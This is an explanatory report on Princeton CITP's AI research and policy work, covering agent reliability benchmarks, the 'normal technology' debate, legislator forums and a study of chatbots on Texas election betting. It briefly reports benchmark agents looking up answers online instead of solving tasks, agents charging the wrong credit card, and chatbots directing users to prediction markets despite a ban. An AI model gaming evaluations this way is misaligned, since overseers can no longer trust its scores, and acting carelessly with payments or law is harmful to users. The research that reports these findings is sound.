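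The team also used AI to read the agents' logs and found behavior that a score based only on completed tasks could miss. Some agents had searched online for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the problem, and some had charged the wrong credit card in flight-booking tasks.

By late 2026, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* listed 26,597 runs, but the team had stopped adding new models to concentrate on other work. The team had also declared that CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, was solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher on it after the team switched to a newer scaffold and corrected some grading errors, so its earlier low score was partly due to the team's own setup.

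The newer work is about reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Narayanan (2026) tested 15 models with twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports the same pattern over 24 months of model releases, with barely any improvement on open-ended tasks.

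If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. One success in five may be enough for a programmer who can check each answer, but an airline that lets an agent rebook its customers needs it to succeed consistently.

Agents have become better at estimating how often they are right overall, but not consistently better at predicting which tasks they will fail, so users still do not know which answers to check.

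Liu (2026) audited HAL and another leaderboard in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* and found measurement errors. In one case, a general-purpose agent appeared to trail a specialized one by 13 points on certain airline tasks. About half of the general-purpose agent's conversations had ended in a way that never triggered the grader, and the system had recorded them as failures. When Liu graded them, the overall gap closed. HAL's maintainers confirmed three errors within five weeks. Liu could do the audit because the team had published its logs, but the errors are a good reason not to read much into small differences between agents.

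### The "normal technology" argument

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who was his doctoral student, have used this kind of research to make a broader argument. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they said that generative AI was improving quickly but that companies often oversold AI that predicts what people will do. The Fragile Families Challenge was part of their evidence. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, discusses the longer-term future.

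Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the industrial revolution, so they do not use "normal" to mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. These are their own views. CITP has no official position on the question, and the notice for Narayanan's 2026 seminar there included a disclaimer that sponsoring an event does not mean endorsing the views in it.

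Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument by distinguishing what AI can do from what people use it for. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Experiences like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor found that people in many high-stakes areas still used simple statistical models decades after researchers had developed better ones.

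If so, institutions will largely set the pace of change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine as an example. AI may soon discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They criticize AI executives for ignoring such bottlenecks and others for treating them as fixed. They would instead ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. The three have started a nonprofit, STABL, to study questions like this.

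Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think society cannot rely only on making models safe or restricting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected defense. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or none at all.

### Critics and the authors' reply

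The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes AI rapidly taking over AI research, disputes most of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning its goals with theirs.

*AI is not normal technology*, another critique, published on LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already wrong or soon will be. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. That prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots were statistically tied. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

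*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) makes the best case that progress in 2026 supports those who expected rapid change. AI systems have found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In 2022, expert forecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won. Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" skeptics and sympathizes with their arguments, but he thinks those arguments show, at most, that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect.

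A mathematical proof does not refute a claim about how quickly hospitals adopt software. Kapoor and colleagues now say they expect capabilities to keep improving fast. But this makes their position on safety more urgent, because if models improve in months and institutions take decades to adapt, attackers may get powerful tools long before society becomes resilient to them. On a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up preparations for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track," which looks too optimistic.

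The most important disagreement is about AI that automates AI research, which could improve itself faster and faster. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break in the trend, such as this kind of self-improvement. This exception is large because his main opponents expect such a break within a few years.

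He and his colleagues have therefore tested how close it is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

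The agents did all the engineering without help but showed poor judgment. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, tested hypotheses on tiny datasets and spent less than half their budget. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the approach. A second system, tested on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. However, the test covered only two questions, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and developers have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test.

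Narayanan thinks developers could soon fix these weaknesses, and he does not rest his case on them. In a September 2026 post, he argued that automating every task in a job would still not automate the whole job, because people would do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He gave the example of software engineering, where AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but the companies still need engineers and the benefits to users are unclear.

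Evidence from November weakens that comparison. According to Williams, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. So AI assistance seems to be speeding up AI progress while people are still involved, but this doesn't show whether the speedup can continue without them. Narayanan wants regulators to focus on the fully closed loop, where people are no longer involved, because they could lose control of the process at that point.

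### Augmentation or automation

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that the field puts too much effort into replacing workers and too little into making them more capable. They propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so a person can intervene before the work is finished. They imagine coding agents that produce only finished programs, with no readable source code. Programmers could use or reject these programs but could not easily improve them. Unger and Narayanan think AI puts many other professions in roughly that position.

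They also want agents that respond quickly enough for conversation, because a user who waits 20 minutes after every question is delegating rather than collaborating.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, objects that a tool's design does not determine its effect on jobs. Automation can make a product so much cheaper that demand soars and companies hire more people to make it. By the same logic, a tool that helps each worker do more may leave a company needing fewer workers. This is a good objection to any promise that augmentation will protect employment, but it does not affect Unger and Narayanan's other reason for wanting readable agents, that people can understand and correct them.

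In a post on CITP's blog, Kshirsagar called Narayanan's proposal inspiring but asked whether the current spending on AI depends on automation. An AI company can charge more for replacing an employee than for a tool that makes the employee somewhat faster, and investors may be counting on the higher price. Narayanan answers in the abstract for CITP's *AI Agents and the Augmentation Agenda* that automation is already struggling commercially. If he is right, customers will push developers towards augmentation. But developers that have already paid for data centers on the assumption that AI will replace workers have a strong reason to keep pursuing automation.

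## Briefings and forums for lawmakers and officials

CITP shares its research with federal policymakers through the Princeton AI Dialogues, a series of briefings and private meetings that it runs with SPIA's Washington center. It has a separate forum for state legislators, and its researchers also send written advice to governments.

### Federal briefings

The AI Policy Precepts, the smallest events in the series, are named after Princeton's small discussion classes. Officials and congressional staff work through case studies with Princeton experts at a roundtable. Princeton SPIA's *The Princeton AI Dialogues* lists four rounds, with participants from the White House, the intelligence agencies, several departments including Defense and Justice, and House and Senate offices.

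Princeton faculty have also invited several federal chief AI officers to working dinners to look for research ideas and discuss how Princeton could help the officers carry out new federal requirements. Mayer, one of the professors in the series, was chief AI officer at the Justice Department.

Congressional briefings, which began in 2024, are more open. In December 2025 Narayanan, Kshirsagar and Rose Guingrich, who studies the psychology and ethics of how people interact with AI, briefed the House and Senate on AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. They covered mental health risks, children's online safety, state and federal regulation, and technical safeguards. Hearing about the law and the technology together helps because, for example, a rule that keeps children away from these chatbots works only if developers can tell which users are children.

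Princeton SPIA announced House and Senate briefings for April 2026 on whether AI is replacing jobs or redesigning them. The scheduled speakers were Narayanan; Liat Krawczyk, who runs the New Jersey AI Hub; and Harry Holzer, a former chief economist at the Department of Labor. The panel combined computer science, job training and labor economics, but it included nobody from groups such as the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change than Narayanan does. Staff who wanted to hear the case for sudden, widespread automation would have needed another source.

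Princeton SPIA names the offices that took part in the series but does not name any bill, rule or agency decision that followed. The attendance shows that CITP can reach people who write policy. Showing that it changed their decisions would require other evidence, such as a participant's account or an official document that cites a briefing.

### Written advice

CITP's written comments are easier to examine because they are public. In May 2025, twelve Princeton researchers, including Narayanan, Kapoor, Salganik and Kshirsagar, advised the government on a new version of the AI research plan that Felten's subcommittee had commissioned in 2016. They made three main requests in CITP's *Comments of Researchers at Princeton University* (2025).

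The first was to help people and organizations use AI, in addition to funding new inventions. The researchers pointed out that electricity took 40 years to make factories more productive, because owners first had to redesign the whole building around it. To avoid a similar delay, they wanted the government to invest in training, open government data and a more reliable power grid, and to test AI carefully in public services. They linked to a 2024 report by the news site The Markup that New York City's chatbot had told businesses to break the law.

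The researchers also asked for support for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, but a company may withdraw a closed one. They wanted the government to pay for computing infrastructure so that universities could work with open models.

Third, they asked for long-term research on jobs, because existing results conflicted. In one trial, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service workers by 14%, and that of newer, less skilled workers by 34%. But a Danish study found that chatbots saved only 3% of working time and had no effect on wages.

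Further requests included a shared facility where independent researchers could test commercial models. The facility would help researchers who lack money or computing power, and might reduce their fear of legal action from the developers.

The first request closely follows Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" essay, published the month before. The researchers cited the essay, and Kapoor did much of the drafting. Universities, including Princeton, would also gain from the research money and computing power. The advice may still be right, but officials should read it as an argument for a particular view of AI, made by people with an interest in some of the spending.

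CITP's members have also advised governments alongside outside experts. Ali reports in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that Narayanan, Felten and Kapoor were among 100 experts who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government released in early 2025. Kapoor led a section on open models that drew on a workshop CITP held in September 2023. This is good evidence that the center's work reached an official document, although the report made no policy recommendations.

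Kapoor argued that governments should judge an open model by its "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology. In 2023 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. Kapoor replied that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

Comparing a model with the alternatives is sensible, but Kapoor's example leaves out part of the risk. Unlike an encyclopedia, a model can find the relevant facts, put them in order and explain what went wrong after a failed attempt. The baseline for the comparison also shifts with each release, so if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing.

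### The 2025 conference on public services

In June 2025 CITP helped organize "Shaping the Future of AI", a conference at Princeton on how governments could use AI in the public interest. More than 120 policymakers, researchers and government leaders attended. The other organizers included the National Governors Association and the office of New Jersey's chief AI strategist. Kshirsagar and Sophie Luskin, an Emerging Scholar at the center, wrote the conference report, and Kshirsagar, in *The Promise of “Public AI”*, summarized the four choices it sets out for states:

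- **Small pilots or large investments.** A pilot fits into an existing budget and carries little political risk. A project that changes how a government works needs money and support that outlast an election.
- **Internal tools or public services.** Software that processes documents is more reliable and attracts less scrutiny than software that deals with citizens, but the public may notice less benefit.
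- **Starting early or preparing first.** A state can adopt "minimum viable governance", just enough rules to begin using AI, and accept some gaps. Building up staff and oversight first takes longer but could make the government more accountable.
- **Hype or transparency.** State leaders said that constituents respond better to honesty about problems than to exaggerated promises.

The first three are real trade-offs. New York's chatbot illustrates the second, since a shop owner may act on a wrong answer that a city employee using an internal tool might recognize as a mistake. The fourth is hardly a choice, because the state leaders had found that hype works badly.

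### The State AI Policy Forum

CITP held the first meeting of its State AI Policy Forum, for state legislators and their staff, on 26 September 2025. Attendance is by invitation. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not attribute it to anyone. A steering committee of legislators guides the choice of topics. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) announced the first meeting and invited scholars from other universities to join an advisory council.

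State legislators had recently lost a similar group, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which brought together more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, coordinated it. According to the forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and staff. The group followed the Chatham House Rule and had a steering committee of lawmakers, chaired by James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut.

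In October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) described itself as a "neutral convenor". Four months later it withdrew from the lawmakers' group, after opponents of state AI laws had made accusations about its role. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied that the forum was bringing European-style regulation to the states. He said that lawmakers set the group's agenda and that the forum had played no part in an AI bill by Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican on the steering committee. Capriglione had worked on the bill with a well-known conservative organization. But Polonetsky worried that misunderstandings about the group would damage the forum's wider reputation. In April 2025 Maroney said the group was "on pause", according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025).

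CITP's Forum does much of the same work but does not seem to be a formal successor. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* calls it a new group that aims to give legislators a fresh start.

The two groups also differ in how close they come to writing laws. Members of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group said in an open letter that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and would release draft model bills by the beginning of January. They added that a model bill from some members did not imply support from the others. Kshirsagar says CITP's Forum concentrates on "knowledge building rather than outcomes". This may make it a less obvious target, though its members can still write bills in their own legislatures.

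There is little public information about the Forum's 2026 meetings, so it is unclear how many there were, what they covered or whether they affected any legislation.

### Chatbots and elections

The Tech Policy Clinic also produces research that legislators can use directly. Before the 2026 midterm elections, it began studying how chatbots handle questions about voting and elections. CITP cited a 2026 Pew survey in which 42% of US adults said they used AI chatbots to search for information.

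One of these studies, *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), tested whether five chatbots took account of Texas's ban on election betting. Betting on an election is a misdemeanor in Texas, and 32 states have similar bans. Texas also passed a law in 2025 against deploying AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to commit crimes. Prem and Kshirsagar used free accounts, with memory turned off, for models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI, the maker of Grok.

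They ran each chatbot ten times. In each run, they first asked whether betting on elections is legal in Texas. Then, in a new session, they wrote that they lived in Austin and wanted to bet $100 on the state's Senate race. They asked for the odds and where to place the bet, without naming a company. Finally, they asked whether there were any restrictions they should know about.

In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot sent the would-be bettor to a prediction market, usually Kalshi or Polymarket, where people trade contracts on future events. In 37 runs it presented the market as a lawful place to bet, sometimes with a warning that the law was unsettled. Fewer than half of the answers mentioned the ban, although every chatbot mentioned it when Prem and Kshirsagar asked about it directly.

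The chatbots had the relevant information but often failed to use it when it mattered to the user. Testing only their knowledge of the law would have missed this problem.

The Texas ban's legal status is unclear because the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission claims exclusive authority over prediction markets, which would override state bans. Utah and other states dispute this claim, and two federal appeals courts have taken different positions on it. Prem and Kshirsagar argue that the Texas ban remains in force unless a court rules otherwise. They do not try to settle whether the chatbots' answers would break the state's AI law, which depends on what counts as intentional encouragement.

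The study is strong evidence about one question in one state. The 50 runs used the same wording, so they show that the behavior is consistent, but not how it changes with other questions. Asking the same question as a user in a state that allows election betting would show whether the chatbots adjust their answers to local law. The imaginary user had already decided to bet, so the study does not show that chatbots persuade people to start. Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships to supply their data to Google, Perplexity and Grok, but those deals cannot fully explain the results, because the test also included OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots.

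Prem and Kshirsagar suggest that lawmakers encourage developers to add stronger safeguards. A simple one would be to mention a state's ban whenever a user gives a location and asks where to bet.

### A guide for newsrooms

In June 2026, CITP and New York University's journalism institute held a one-day workshop on how to establish facts when AI can generate convincing photographs, voices, documents and websites. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reported the findings in July, and a short guide for newsrooms followed.

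The guide distinguishes authentication, which establishes where an image came from and whether someone has altered it, from verification, which establishes whether the image shows what it seems to show. For example, a photograph that seems to show part of an Iranian missile outside a school could be authentic even if the object is not part of an Iranian missile.

C2PA, a technical standard for authenticating images, attaches a record of a photograph's origin and edits to the file. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organization that tried to use the standard. The software for importing photographs deleted the records until the organization persuaded the supplier to fix the problem. Its publishing software still removes them, so readers never see them. Publishing the full record could also reveal the location of a reporter or an anonymous source.

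Journalists at the workshop also had trouble with detection tools. A tool may report 70% confidence that AI did not generate an image, but an editor has to decide whether to publish it. Reporters said they would prefer a yes or no, which would be easier to use but would hide the uncertainty. The guide recommends a better approach, which is to combine several tools with other checks and treat no single tool as proof that something is real or fake.

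The guide lists tools for images, audio, video and documents, drawing on existing collections such as one from the investigative group Bellingcat. Chen, who helped write the report, says CITP has not tested every tool and does not endorse them. This is a serious limitation for newsrooms without technical staff. Schellmann and colleagues recommend shared services that would test the tools continuously, which would help these newsrooms more than a longer list.

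### Is CITP a neutral venue?

CITP calls the State AI Policy Forum a "neutral venue". Kshirsagar argues that legislators hear from lobbyists who say regulation would be harmful and from advocacy groups that warn of danger, and need somewhere to compare these claims with evidence. He thinks confidentiality makes the discussion more candid, because a legislator can admit to not understanding a technology, or question a colleague's bill, without worrying that an opponent will quote the remark.

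But if a legislator adopts a speaker's idea, confidentiality keeps voters from learning where it came from or what objections others raised. Confidentiality also makes it hard for CITP to show that the Forum is useful.

The steering committee is a safeguard because it gives legislators influence over the topics. The choice of speakers matters just as much, and CITP's own experts have published strong views, such as Narayanan's case for AI that assists workers. The Princeton AI Dialogues also hosted a launch event for Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*.

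A venue can be nonpartisan and give people who disagree a fair hearing, but it can't achieve neutrality by inviting only people without opinions, because experts usually have opinions about their subject. Kapoor praised the International AI Safety Report for bringing together experts with "wildly different opinions" and said it was useful to set out where they disagreed. The Forum could do the same by inviting Narayanan's critics to speak alongside him, and CITP could publish the main arguments from both sides without saying who made them.
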